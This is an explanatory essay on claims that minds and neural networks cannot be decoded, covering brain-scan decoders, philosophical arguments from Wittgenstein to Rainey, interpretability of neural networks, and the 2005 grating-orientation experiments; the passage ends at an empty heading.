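# Claims that minds and neural networks cannot be decoded, and how they have fared

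## What does it mean to say that decoding is impossible in principle?

Decoding is the attempt to work out what a person perceives or thinks, or what an artificial neural network represents, from measurements of activity inside the brain or network. Neuroscientists have been decoding human brain scans since about 2001. In a related project called mechanistic interpretability, computer scientists try to explain a trained network's behaviour by finding the internal parts and steps that produce it. Both projects have had critics who thought the goal was out of reach, either temporarily or permanently.

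For *The Myth of Mind Control* (2004), Horgan asked several neuroscientists whether anyone could compile a "dictionary" for translating patterns of neural activity into memories, perceptions and thoughts. Bruce McNaughton, who recorded from the brains of rats as they ran mazes, answered, "Don't count on it in the 21st century, or even in the 22nd." In May 2023, Alexander Huth's team at the University of Texas at Austin published a decoder that turned brain scans into text. According to the US National Institutes of Health summary *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), the team built a separate decoder for each of three people from scans made during 16 hours of spoken stories, and the output often kept the gist of new stories but seldom the exact words.

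Huth's team may have overturned McNaughton's two-century forecast nineteen years after he made it. But his stated reasons concerned memories, and the team mostly recovered the rough meaning of speech that people were hearing at the time. Whether the result counts against the forecast depends on what McNaughton ruled out and what he meant by "cannot".

### Four kinds of "cannot"

A claim that decoding is conceptually impossible rests on what the words mean. In 2012 the neuroscientists Frank Tong and Michael Pratte proposed that genuine mind reading must recover information that is "fundamentally private and subjective". Rathkopf, Heinrichs and Heinrichs (2022), in *Can we read minds by imaging brains?*, rejected this condition. If information is private in that strong sense, nobody can check that a decoder got it right, and asking the person would be ordinary communication, which mind reading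 is supposed to do without. The condition therefore makes mind reading impossible by definition, however good the scanner, and a scanner's failure to read minds is not evidence for that impossibility.

To claim that decoding is physically impossible is to claim that the signal does not carry the information. If ten different experiences leave only five distinguishable traces in a recording, no analysis will tell all ten apart. Horgan compared detecting thoughts with a scanner to standing outside a baseball stadium and trying to follow individual conversations in the roar of the crowd. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about sensor placement in *Brain-to-Language Decoding*: clever alignment of recordings cannot replace measurements of neurons that nobody sampled. Such claims always apply to a particular instrument, since a microphone in the stands could pick up conversations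 that are inaudible from outside. One successful decoding is enough to refute such a claim, provided lucky guesses and outside hints are excluded, because it proves that the information was there.

A mathematical "cannot" means that no procedure will do the job, or none that finishes in a reasonable time. A network of 300 units that are each either on or off has 2^300 possible states, about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A method that must visit every state is well defined but useless in practice. Some theorems are stricter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite a 2019 result by Locatello and colleagues that no method can in general separate tangled data into its underlying factors without either labels or assumptions about how the data are structured. This theorem does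 not rule out sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to rewrite a model's activity as a few active features out of many, because researchers who use them already assume that few features are active at once. That assumption may be wrong, but that is a separate problem.

The practical "cannot" refers to the limits of today's tools, data and knowledge. Jim Haxby, who led the first decoding study in 2001, was trying by 2013 to build a decoder that would work for everybody. He told Scientific American, for its article *Mind-reading Technology Speeds Ahead*, that at the moment "you just can't line up these patterns of activity well enough". Only the conceptual, physical and mathematical versions are claims that decoding is impossible in principle.

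### From "not yet" to "never"

In practice, people shift from one kind of claim to another, often within a page. When Horgan put the dictionary question to Ted Berger, who was designing memory chips at the University of Southern California, Berger gave only a practical answer: "It's certainly not possible with what we know at the moment." He added that he did not know it to be impossible. McNaughton gave a forecast with a date, though a remote one, and allowed that years of recording might yield an imperfect dictionary for a single person. By its end, Horgan's article described the uniqueness of each individual as "a fundamental barrier". On the contributors' page of the same magazine, *Discover*, Horgan went further and said that each brain's private code "can never be broken".

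Four years later he took much of it back. In *Changing My Mind About the Mind-Body Problem* (2008), Horgan explained that a complete decoding had seemed impossibly remote because the technologies for probing living brains "were so crude". These had since improved, and he was now "cautiously optimistic" that scientists would crack the neural code within a few decades. Better instruments cannot remove a barrier of principle, so his doubt had been practical, at least in large part. Then in *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, published in Scientific American in 2016, he reported the neurobiologist Steven Rose's view that decoding individual brains would always be extraordinarily difficult, and concluded that each psyche is "fundamentally irreducible". Even permanent difficulty does not imply irreducibility. Other writers have made the same inference, but Horgan's published record of it is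 unusually clear.

### What the scanners record

A physical limit on decoding applies to a particular signal, so it matters what each machine measures. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the firing of nerve cells indirectly. Active brain tissue draws in oxygenated blood, and the scanner detects the change in the blood's magnetic properties. This change is slow. *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026) puts its peak at six to eight seconds after the nerve cells fire, while *Social Cognition in Schizophrenia* puts it at four to five. A single burst of activity affects the signal for about ten seconds, and *fMRI2GES* (2025) notes that an English speaker says around 20 words in that time. Every scan taken during speech therefore mixes the traces of many words.

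fMRI does better in spatial resolution, though a voxel, the smallest volume that a scan measures separately, is still enormous beside a neuron. In 2004, according to *fMRI Beyond the Clinic*, the best machines had voxels of 1.5 by 1.5 by 4 millimetres, the size of a grain of rice, and about 150,000 of them made up a brain. The brain has somewhat under 100 billion nerve cells, so each voxel held more than half a million on average. The decoder of 2023 used larger voxels than these, so smaller voxels were not what made story decoding possible in the years between. Yang and colleagues list its voxels as cubes 2.6 millimetres on a side, which is about 18 cubic millimetres, compared with 9 for the 2004 voxels.

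Electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measure brain activity more precisely in time than in space. EEG electrodes on the scalp pick up electrical potentials, and MEG sensors around the head pick up the magnetic fields of neural currents. Both can take a reading about every thousandth of a second. But two typical set-ups in the survey by Yang and colleagues have 128 electrodes and 208 magnetic sensors for the whole head, and a single EEG electrode pools the activity of about 10 square centimetres. According to *Simultaneous EEG-fMRI*, fMRI gives a three-dimensional map that EEG cannot match, while EEG can follow events that are over before the blood has responded. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) tried to decode single words in 723 people and found MEG easier to decode than EEG.

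Electrodes implanted in the brain avoid the delay and most of the blur, but they cover very little of the brain. Yang and colleagues describe a speech decoder that used 256 microelectrodes in a single region. So the claim that "brain scans cannot show X" is incomplete unless it specifies the type of scan.

### What is open to view in a neural network

An artificial neural network has none of these measurement problems. It consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Its weights are numbers, fixed by training, that set how strongly each unit affects units in the next layer. Its activations are the numbers the units produce for a particular input. Suppose a unit receives 3 and 4 from two earlier units, with weights of 2 and −1. It adds 2 × 3 and −1 × 4 to get 2. Many networks then change negative totals to zero, but this total is positive, so the unit's activation is 2. A large language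 model does this with billions of weights, and anyone who has the model's files can print every number.

Nobody can tell from the arithmetic what the 2 represents. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress how odd it is that understanding "remains elusive" when observations of a network are exact, experiments on it are perfectly repeatable, and researchers can change any number and run it again. The relevant variables, called features, are usually not single units or weights. A feature may be a pattern spread across many units, and researchers have to propose it and test for it, much as physicists did with subatomic particles. Leibniz, in a passage that Horgan quotes, imagined a thinking machine enlarged until one could walk into it like a mill and find only parts pushing one another. Interpretability researchers have been able to look at the parts of a network for years, and unlike Leibniz's visitor,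 they can also change them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Harding, use this advantage to define when a pattern of activations represents something, such as the property of being written in French. First, the pattern must carry information about the property, so that a simple classifier can tell French from other text using the pattern alone. Second, the network must use that information, so deleting the pattern should make the network worse at handling French. Third, the pattern must be able to misrepresent, so that copying it into the processing of an English sentence makes the network respond as if the sentence were French. A classifier that succeeds shows only that the first condition is met.

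Anyone who has an artificial network's weights can inspect its full state, so there is almost no physical barrier to decoding it. A claim that such networks cannot be understood has to rest on conceptual, mathematical or practical grounds.

### Identifying, reconstructing, explaining

People also use "decoding" for tasks of very different difficulty. The easiest is identifying an item from a list. In 2008 Jack Gallant's team at Berkeley built a decoder that picked out which of 120 pictures a person was looking at, where guessing would succeed less than one time in a hundred. The list makes the task easier because it always contains the answer. In reconstruction, the decoder has no list and has to produce the picture, film or sentence itself. Gallant's group went on to make crude movies of what people were watching. Language decoders took longer to move from identification to reconstruction.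 When Huth and his co-workers introduced theirs, they noted that earlier decoders that didn't require surgery could only choose from a small set of letters, words or phrases. Yang and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of reconstruction, insisting on separate tests for recovering the meaning of a sentence and for transcribing its words.

Explaining the brain's mechanism is a separate task from decoding its activity. Correlations between brain activity and the outside world are enough to steer a robotic hand, as Scientific American noted in 2013, but they don't show how the brain produces or uses that activity. Rathkopf and colleagues borrow an example from the neuroscientists Kay and Naselaris. Suppose a decoder can tell from one brain region whether someone is watching an action film or a romantic comedy. The region need not have anything to do with film genres, because action films may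 contain more visual energy. Rathkopf and colleagues conclude that understanding brain function may be harder than reading minds.

The same gap appears with neural networks, where an explanation can be faithful to what the network computes in two senses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful only if its intermediate steps also match the model's. A good reconstruction refutes a sceptic who said reconstruction was impossible, even if the mechanism remains unexplained, but it does not refute one who doubts that anyone will explain the mechanism.

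### Grading a decoder

Rathkopf and colleagues define mind reading as making a prediction about the experimental condition that reveals mental content, using neural data alone, while the subject is not deliberately signalling in words or any agreed code. By this definition, mind reading is more than twenty years old. Even an experiment that only detects whether someone is looking at a face or a house qualifies. They admit that this is underwhelming, so they grade experiments on four dimensions.

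Granularity is how finely the decoder discriminates. A decoder that can tell apart 1,000 photographs almost perfectly is more fine-grained than one that can do so with only 500. Granularity sets a modest limit on what can be decoded in principle. A person shown a chair may think "that's a chair", or that it is a Barcelona chair, or that Mies van der Rohe designed it in 1929, and so on without end. Some possible thought will always be more complex than a given experiment can resolve, so no technology will recover every arbitrary thought accurately, though most thoughts may still be within reach.

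Generalizability is the distance between the data used to build the decoder and the data used to test it. A decoder that works on new people is more generalizable than one that works only on the person it was trained on. In a 2017 study, van den Hurk and colleagues trained a model on blind participants and used it to decode which category of sound sighted participants were hearing. The model generalized across people, but its granularity was low because it distinguished only four categories.

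Independence from the stimulus is the degree to which the decoded activity comes from something other than what the experimenters presented. It is low when someone watches a film and high when they let their mind wander. High independence makes it hard to check whether the decoder was right, since nobody else knows what the person was thinking. Rissman and colleagues avoided this problem in 2016 by having participants wear cameras for three weeks. The team could later tell almost perfectly from a participant's brain activity which photographs came from that participant's own life.

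Independence from background knowledge concerns how much of the answer was available without the brain data. Rathkopf and colleagues compare reliance on background knowledge to a psychic who picks a very common name and asks, "Who is X?" A 2016 film decoder from Huth, Gallant and colleagues relied on it less blatantly. It chose among 1,705 labels using a dictionary database, which included facts such as that every station wagon is a car. The database made finer labels possible, but it also meant that a smaller share of the result was due to the brain data. The same question applies on a larger scale to any decoder that uses a language model's estimates of which sentences are likely (its prior).

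The list leaves out accuracy because some experiments have already reached the maximum, and because a score of 95 per cent for decoding faces and houses cannot be compared with 60 per cent for decoding dreams.

### Scoring a claim

Scoring a claim fairly requires recording the claimant's exact words, the date, the reason given, and the task said to be impossible. The reason matters because a prediction can fail while the argument behind it still holds, or the reverse. Each claim then gets one of four verdicts.

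| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Refuted | Someone has done what the claimant ruled out, in the sense the claimant meant |
| Partly refuted | Someone has done part of it, or has done it only under narrower conditions |
| Standing | Nobody has done it, and it is clear what doing it would look like; or a proof excludes it within stated assumptions |
| Not testable | No result could count as success |

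A single experiment can refute a claim that something will never be done soon after someone makes it, but without a proof, no number of failures can confirm it. "Standing" on this scale therefore often means only "not refuted so far". McNaughton's forecast could fail at any time but cannot fully succeed before the year 2200. The same scale applies to optimistic predictions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted, in a remark that Horgan reported, that by 2020 implants would let us make "thought-activated Google searches". This prediction included a date and a specific ability, and for the general public it failed.

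## Is there a philosophical argument that thoughts cannot be read from brains?

Philosophers have given several reasons for doubting that anyone could read a thought from a brain, and most of them have nothing to do with the quality of scanners. The best known come from Ludwig Wittgenstein in the 1940s and from Donald Davidson, Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge in the 1970s. The physician Raymond Tallis made a related argument in a newspaper in 2013. These arguments rule out very different things, and some don't rule out anything that neuroscientists have tried to do, although all of them look like claims that reading thoughts is conceptually impossible because they start from a view about what thoughts are.

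Researchers can train a decoder by scanning a volunteer's brain for many hours and labeling the scans with what she is hearing, or what she says she is thinking about. A program learns which patterns of brain activity tend to go with which labels. Later she keeps quiet, and the program has to supply the labels from new scans. Rathkopf and colleagues count only this later stage as mind reading, and they let the volunteer talk during training. For the decoder to work, the patterns have to go with the labels reliably, though not without exception, and the labels have to mean something. The labels have meaning because the volunteer and the researchers already share a language and a world.

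### Wittgenstein's seed

Wittgenstein made the argument in a single remark from the late 1940s, published posthumously as number 608 in *Zettel* (1967). No supposition seemed more natural to him than that thinking has "no process in the brain correlated" with it. He inferred that, if so, nobody could read thoughts from brain processes.

He assumes that when he talks or writes, a system of impulses goes out from his brain and corresponds to his words. But he questions why the system should continue further in, towards the centre, and suggests that the order in our speech might arise "out of chaos". He imagines a kind of plant whose seeds always grow into the same kind of plant as the parent, although nothing in the seed corresponds to the plant. Someone could predict what would grow from a seed only by knowing its history, not by examining it. Thoughts, he suggests, might be like that. In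 a neighbouring remark he says that if this idea upsets our concepts of causality, "it is high time they were upset".

If Wittgenstein's supposition is true, a decoder aimed at thinking itself will never beat chance, whatever the scanner. Decoders that pick up commands on their way to the mouth or hand could still work, because he allowed for those outgoing impulses. A speech implant that reads motor signals is therefore not evidence against him. Testing the supposition requires experiments in which nobody is speaking or preparing to speak.

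Wenzel (2022), in *Can thoughts be read from the brain?*, replies that the seed is a bad analogy, since biologists can tell from a seed what kind of plant it will produce. They learned how by watching seeds grow, but they no longer need to know a particular seed's history. Imagining a seed without structure is not an argument that brains lack structure. Wenzel agrees with Wittgenstein that Martians who knew nothing of human life could not read our thoughts from our brains. But he sees no limit to what could be read with that knowledge and a device tuned to the particular brain. He writes that "reading is not reduction," meaning that we can read a thought from the brain without claiming that the thought is nothing but brain activity.

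Wenzel lists more than a dozen studies as evidence. In 2014 Tusche and colleagues predicted from brain activity whether people's unprompted thoughts were pleasant or unpleasant. Horikawa and colleagues predicted the visual content of dreams in 2013, and in 2017 Wang and colleagues mapped 240 propositions to the patterns of brain activity that appeared when people read them. The list is uneven. Wenzel concedes that some of the work is "not yet reading", and one study concerns the brain rhythms that precede a bat's calls. But even a modest result is enough to contradict Wittgenstein's supposition that no brain process is correlated with thinking. If that were true, nobody should be able to tell a pleasant daydream from an unpleasant one by looking at brain activity.

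Other parts of Wenzel's reply are weaker. He says that all the relevant causes of an utterance are in the speaker's head, but that is the point a follower of Wittgenstein would dispute. He also counts unconscious processing as "thought", such as whatever was going on in the mathematician Henri Poincaré before a solution came to him as he stepped onto a bus. A defender of the argument can answer that this changes the subject.

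The best defence of Wittgenstein concerns how we decide what someone is thinking. Peter Hacker, whom Wenzel quotes at length, holds that nothing need be going through the mind of Rodin's *Thinker* while he works at a problem. What happened before, what he can go on to do, and what he would do if circumstances changed make it true that he is thinking. Roger Teichmann compares thinking to inheriting a house. The inheritance is real, but no particular event corresponds to it, and a physical examination of the heir would not find it. Hans-Johann Glock adds that when someone asks us what exactly we meant, we paraphrase rather than inspect an inner process.

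If all this is right, a person's sincere explanation settles what she was thinking. When the output of a decoder trained on such explanations conflicts with hers, that is no reason to reject her explanation. The output could still match what she says most of the time.

Wittgenstein may also have been describing a possibility rather than making a prediction. He wrote that there is "no reason why this should not really hold" for our thoughts. Discovering that human brains are orderly does not show that they had to be. In 1951, as Wenzel reports, Wittgenstein imagined the invention of a mechanical lie detector and asked whether it would change how we live. He wrote, "How could I answer that?" That would be an odd response from someone who thought he had proved such machines impossible, and it counts against MIT Technology Review's *Peering Inside the Workings of the Brain*, which treats remark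 608 as an "interdiction" on neuroscience.

Richard McDonough goes further in *Spengler, Wittgenstein and the Emergence of Language and Thought*, arguing that the remark cannot be a theory about the brain because Wittgenstein forbade philosophers to advance theories. He takes the "centre" to be everyday human activity and the "chaos" to be the creative disorder of human history, and he thinks nearly all other commentators have read the passage backwards. His reading fits Wittgenstein's declared method better than it fits the remark, whose opening sentence is about brain processes and whether anyone could read thoughts from them. McDonough's quotation omits the clause about reading thoughts, although he had included it in *Wittgenstein, German Organicism, Chaos, and the Center of Life* (2004).

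Remark 608 is refuted if it is read as a hypothesis that nothing in human brains is correlated with thinking. It can also be read as a reminder that our concept of thought does not guarantee any such correlation, and that claim is not testable. The reminder is probably closer to what Wittgenstein intended, but only the hypothesis would have given neuroscientists a reason to stop looking for a correlation.

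### Davidson's missing laws

Davidson, in *Mental Events* (1970), set out to reconcile three principles that seem to clash:

1. Some mental events cause physical events, and some physical events cause mental ones. Somebody's decisions helped to sink the *Bismarck*, and an approaching ship can cause a man to believe that a ship is approaching.
2. Any two events related as cause and effect fall under a strict law, meaning one without exceptions.
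3. There are no strict laws by which anyone can predict or explain mental events.

The first two principles suggest that strict laws must connect minds with brains, which contradicts the third. Davidson resolves this by arguing that a law applies to events only under certain descriptions. A single event can be both a decision and a burst of nerve activity, but the strict law applies to it only when it is described as nerve activity. It follows that every mental event with a physical cause or effect is a physical event. Davidson called this position anomalous monism. It is "monism" because there is only one kind of event, and "anomalous" because events described as thoughts obey no strict laws.

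The third principle is the one that matters for decoding. Davidson supports it by asking how we could define a man's belief that there is life on Mars purely in terms of behaviour. The man says "yes" when asked, but his answer counts only if he understands English, heard the sounds as a question and meant to reply. Each condition added to the definition brings in another mental term. We can make sense of one belief only alongside the person's other beliefs, wishes and intentions, and as evidence comes in we keep adjusting the whole picture so that the person comes out as reasonably rational. Physicists don't have to describe their objects as rational. Because mental and physical descriptions must meet different standards, Davidson concludes that no exact law can connect them. He admits that nothing he can say on this point "deserves to be called a proof".

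Davidson expressly allows for learning from pairings of mental and physical events. If a certain sort of mental event has usually come with a certain sort of physical event, he says, we often have good reason to expect more of the same, "roughly in proportion". The volunteer's decoder does this, starting from thousands of brain patterns that people have already labelled in mental terms. Davidson also writes that someone who knew the entire physical history of the world would not thereby be able to predict a single mental event, described as a mental event. That sounds like a ban on decoding, but it concerns an observer who has only physical descriptions to work with.

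Suppose one pattern turned up 100 times in training, 80 times while the volunteer was thinking about a place and 20 times about a person. When the pattern appears again, the program answers "place" and should be right about four times in five. It relies on a rule of thumb rather than a strict law. McGinn draws the same distinction in *Are There Psychophysical Laws?*, between a law that always holds and a generalization that holds only with some probability or other things being equal.

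Davidson never predicted that decoding would fail, and decoding scores cannot test his thesis that there are no strict laws linking mind and body. He thought that even if someone stumbled on a generalization linking the two with no exceptions, we would have no reason to believe it more than roughly true, so a perfect score would not refute him. A decoder that kept making mistakes however much data it had would fit his thesis, but a noisy scanner could also cause those mistakes.

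### Twin Earth and arthritis

Wittgenstein wrote that if God had looked into our minds, he could not have seen there whom we were speaking of. In the 1970s Putnam and Burge argued in detail for a similar view, now called externalism. According to externalism, what a person means or believes depends partly on things outside the person's head.

*The meaning of 'meaning'* (Putnam, 1975) argues that a speaker's inner state does not settle what his words refer to. Putnam imagined a planet just like ours except that the liquid its people call "water" is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H2O. XYZ looks and tastes the same and fills the lakes and seas, and in 1750 no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. An English speaker on Earth in that year could have an exact duplicate on the other planet, with the same feelings and the same words running through his head. When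 the man on Earth said "water", he would refer to H2O, while his duplicate would refer to XYZ. Putnam also said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concept of one was exactly the same as his concept of the other, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms.

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, made a parallel case for beliefs. A man who has had arthritis for years, and knows a good deal about it, comes to fear that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that it can't have, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. Burge then imagines the man with exactly the same bodily history, pains and inner monologue, but in a community where "arthritis" also covers other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. Burge argues that in this community the man has no beliefs about arthritis, since neither he nor anyone he learned the word from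 uses it to mean arthritis. On his view, the man's beliefs differ between the two cases only because other people use the word differently.

Externalists hold that the content of a thought depends on both the person's brain state and their surroundings. As Burge describes them, his two patients have the same brain state but different thoughts, because their surroundings differ. A procedure that uses only the brain state must give the same output for both patients, so it must be wrong about at least one. If Burge's description is right, no improvement in scanners will make it possible to read the content of every thought from the brain alone.

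The argument does not apply where E stays fixed. The volunteer lives in the same world throughout training and testing, and labels such as "water" and "arthritis" already have the meanings this world gives them. A decoder trained on Putnam's Earthman correctly prints "water". It would mislead only if somebody used it on his double and read the printout as Earth English. Putnam's elm and beech example may point to a more practical limit. If a person's concepts of the two trees are identical, a decoder that relies on meaning alone should confuse them. To do better, it would have to pick up traces of the words' sounds.

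Externalists also disagree about whether thoughts are outside the head. Putnam said that meanings "just ain't in the head". *Foundations of Mind*, a review of Burge's essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, calls this misleading. According to the reviewer, Burge holds that meanings are in the head and that a person's surroundings help determine which meanings those are.

In *Neurorights versus Externalism about Mental Content* (2025), Stephen Rainey, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, applies externalism to the debate over neurorights, which are proposed legal protections for the mind. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect neural data. Rainey asks whether the brain is a sufficient basis for identifying mental content and answers no, or at best a qualified no. Besides Putnam and Burge, he cites Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued that a notebook can be part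 of someone's memory if she relies on it as she would on her own recall. A brain scan would miss whatever she had written there. Rainey adds that we can see the words on a page, but it isn't clear that mental content is in the brain to be read.

The comparison with a page does not help him, because Putnam's argument was about words in the first place. The word "water" in a printed book gets its reference from the lakes and rivers around its readers, just as it does in a speaker's head. If dependence on the outside world made content unreadable, nobody could read a book. Wenzel similarly argues that a book contains only ink and paper, and that people can read it because they know the language. In a shorter paper, *Does Thought Happen In The Brain?*, Wenzel argues that thought is in the brain ontologically but not epistemologically, meaning that thinking happens there but a reader needs knowledge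 from elsewhere to make it out.

Rainey accepts that clever interpretation of brain activity can predict what people are thinking. He proposes calling this "mental state prediction" and controlling it by regulating brain data, without creating new rights against mind reading. That may be good policy, but an employee whose boss could predict her thoughts from a headset would have lost her privacy whether this was called prediction or mind reading.

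Externalism therefore remains an objection to a universal decoder, which would work on any brain without information about its owner's world. Nobody has built one. Externalists made no testable prediction about decoders that take their labels from a shared environment.

### "I live in Stockport"

Raymond Tallis, who spent years treating people with strokes and epilepsy, objects to what he sees as inflated claims for brain scans. In the Guardian's *Think brain scans can reveal our innermost thoughts?* (2013), he attacked the idea that scanners would soon be able to see thoughts. He wrote that even a thought as simple as "I live in Stockport" belongs to "a nexus of significance called a world" and has many meanings and implications. He argues that the brain is necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, because a person's experience is steeped in personal and shared history. In *Brains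 are the means of access to communities of mind*, he concludes that cleverer pictures of brain activity will not give us "direct access to selves, thoughts, beliefs".

Tallis's argument combines holism with a form of externalism. Holism is the view that a thought is what it is only through its connections with other thoughts. Tallis adds that these countless connections run through a world that many people have built together. A scan shows only one brain, so he concludes that it cannot show a thought.

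Davidson accepted something very like the first premise. He held that a belief gets its content from its place in a pattern of other beliefs and attitudes, but he inferred only that strict laws were unavailable. Tallis's stronger conclusion also requires that nobody can identify a thought without surveying all its connections, which would make conversation impossible too. When a stranger on a train says, "I live in Stockport," a passenger who has never been there can understand him well enough without knowing which street he lives in or whether he likes it. Someone who reads the same sentence in a decoder's printout can understand it just as well, because both can draw on shared knowledge of the world.

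Tallis has a stronger argument against the neuroscientist Kathleen Taylor's suggestion that science might one day treat Muslim fundamentalism as a curable mental illness. He replies that "fundamentalism" is an ill-defined cluster of tendencies that takes different forms in different people and depends partly on the judgement of others. A decoder needs labels that people can apply consistently, and there may be none for fundamentalism.

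Tallis's more basic objection is to the claim that the mind is the brain. In his essay for The New Atlantis, *What Neuroscience Cannot Tell Us About Ourselves*, he notes that light travels from a glass to the eye and on to the visual cortex, while the perception points the other way, from the perceiver out to the glass. He argues that nothing in a nerve impulse could make it *about* a glass. He also insists that knowing that a brain is having an experience is different from having the experience oneself. Even if both points are correct, the volunteer's decoder would still work, because it only has to indicate which experience is occurring. That requires brain activity to correlate with experience, and Tallis does not deny such correlations. He remarks on "how exquisitely holes in the brain are correlated with holes in the mind" in his piece on communities of mind.

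Whether his 2013 claim has held up depends on what he meant by seeing a thought. If he meant that scans would not reveal even roughly what was in someone's mind, Huth's team partly refuted him ten years later with the decoder that recovered the gist of stories. The refutation is only partial because the volunteers were following or silently rehearsing a story, and the study did not decode idle thoughts, such as reflections on where they lived. If he meant that a scan would never show everything a thought means to the person who has it, the claim is not testable, because nobody could list everything the thought means and check the scan against it. The person's own description of the thought would also leave some of that meaning out.

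### Labels without meanings

Rainey (2024), in *Rights and Wrongs in Talk of Mind-Reading Technology*, called the 2023 decoder impressive but denied that it had recovered any meanings. On his account, the system finds words that are statistically associated with a brain pattern and with the text so far. It attaches labels to brain states, much as someone might teach a foreigner the Dutch word *konijn* by pointing at a rabbit.

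Rainey gives two reasons why labelling falls short of reading. First, meaning involves more than picking out an object. "Clark Kent" and "Superman" name the same man, but swapping the names ruins the story. Second, people change their minds for reasons, while brain states follow one another through physical causes and a language model's words through statistics.

In the Superman case, a viewer thinks about one man in two ways. This is the reverse of Twin Earth, where Putnam's doubles have matching heads but different liquids around them. Decoders are suited to detecting differences inside the head, and Rainey himself describes Clark Kent and Superman as producing different brain responses that go with different bodies of text. So a decoder trained on one viewer's reports could learn to tell the two names apart. It would not identify them as the same man, but someone reading its output could.

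Rainey also appeals to Rathkopf and colleagues' definition, which requires the prediction to take only neural data as input. He says a language model trained on a large amount of text breaks that rule. He has a case if the definition is read literally. But Rathkopf and his co-authors also treat dependence on background knowledge as a matter of degree, and they graded a film decoder that used a dictionary database and did not disqualify it.

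A more serious problem is that Rainey's claim seems untestable. He holds that the gap between labelling and reading remains even when the output closely matches what people say they were thinking. By this standard, a machine that transcribed every passing thought would still only be labelling. The remaining dispute is over the meaning of the word "reading". Rainey does recognise that a court or a psychiatrist might trust such predictions too much, whether or not they count as reading.

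### One brain state for each thought?

A 2024 article in The Conversation assumes, contrary to Wittgenstein, that every conscious state has a corresponding pattern of firing in the brain, but questions whether anyone can find "precise, one-to-one correspondences" between the two. A mind reader would have to distinguish the pattern for seeing a red rose from the patterns for smelling one, imagining one, or thinking that red roses are your mother's favourite, and do the same for lemons and everything else. Even seeing a face involves much brain activity connected with attention, memory and reporting, and neuroscientists are nowhere near separating this from the activity responsible for the conscious perception.

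Decoding doesn't require one-to-one correspondence between thoughts and brain patterns, as long as each pattern accompanies only one thought. If two different patterns both accompany the thought of a rose, the program can learn both and answer "rose" each time. It has a problem only when a single pattern accompanies two thoughts, say of a rose and of a lemon, because the scan can't then show which one the person is having. A decoder also doesn't have to isolate the activity that produces the experience. It can use activity related to attention or memory if that activity reliably accompanies the experience. The article accepts that brain implants for moving a cursor work in this way, from an "approximate fix", but does not count this as genuine mind reading.

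The article's stronger point is that even a perfect story decoder would capture only thoughts that form a continuous, coherent narrative, while much of mental life is a rapid mixture of perceptions, memories and expectations. Nobody has produced a faithful transcript of that mixture, so the doubt remains, though it is a practical one. The article itself calls it "unwise" to rule out mind reading entirely, given how often AI has recently overcome obstacles that seemed insurmountable.

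## Were brain scans too coarse to show what a person sees?

The philosophical arguments apply to any scanner, but before 2005 neuroscientists also had a physical argument that fMRI could not show even the tilt of the lines a person was looking at. Nerve cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), at the back of the brain, respond most strongly to edges at a particular angle. In monkeys, cells with the same preferred angle sit together in columns 0.3 to 0.5 millimetres wide. A typical voxel was 3 millimetres on a side, so it would have spanned six to ten columns in each direction. According to *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, such a voxel in V1 holds about 40,000 nerve cells. If it contains cells for every angle in roughly equal numbers, its total response should be the same whichever angle the person sees.

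Smaller voxels could not easily solve the problem, because they give a weaker signal relative to the noise, the blood's response spreads several millimetres beyond the active cells, and heads move slightly even in a scanner. Boynton noted in *Imaging orientation selectivity* (2005) that direct measurements finer than a millimetre took massive amounts of averaging and carefully selected volunteers. Most researchers therefore saw little point in comparing V1's responses to lines at different angles.

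### Reading the tilt of a grating

Two experiments published in the same 2005 issue of Nature Neuroscience contradicted this view, and both used ordinary 3-millimetre voxels. In *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, Kamitani and Tong (2005) showed four volunteers a ring filled with stripes at one of eight angles, 22.5 degrees apart. The stripes flashed on and off for 16 seconds and shifted position at random, so no spot on the screen was consistently brighter for one angle than another. Each volunteer saw each angle 20 to 24 times.

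The decoder used the average response of each of 400 voxels in V1 and the neighbouring area V2. From the training scans, it learned a weight for each voxel and each angle. Given a new scan, it computed a weighted sum of the responses for each of the eight angles and chose the angle with the largest sum. It was usually right, and most of its errors were to a neighbouring angle. The root-mean-square error was 18 degrees for the best volunteer and 31 degrees for the worst, while guessing would give an error of about 53 degrees.

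To test whether the decoder was picking up eye movements along the stripes, Kamitani and Tong showed volunteers different gratings to the left and right of the centre of gaze. Each half of the brain receives signals from the opposite side of the view. Using activity from one half to choose between two angles, the decoder identified the angle on the opposite side 96 per cent of the time and the angle on the same side 55 per cent of the time, close to chance. Eye movements would have affected both halves. The decoder also worked almost as well on scans made a month or more after it was trained.

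In another test, volunteers looked at a plaid made of two overlaid gratings and attended to one of them. A decoder trained on single gratings identified the attended grating nearly 80 per cent of the time, although the image was the same whichever one they attended to.

Haynes and Rees (2005), in *Predicting the orientation of invisible stimuli*, used gratings at only two angles, 45 degrees to the left or right, but decoded the angle from a single brain image, which took at most two seconds to record. The decoder was right about 80 per cent of the time. (Each grating stayed in view for 30 seconds, although Boynton's commentary describes a two-second presentation.) When Haynes and Rees averaged the activity across V1, as researchers normally did, they found no difference between the two angles, so the usual analysis had been discarding the information.

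They also flashed gratings for 17 milliseconds between masking patterns, so that four volunteers could not see the tilt. Forced to guess, the volunteers were right 50.3 per cent of the time. The decoder, using their V1 activity, was right about 57 per cent of the time, a small but reliable advantage.

### How weak signals add up

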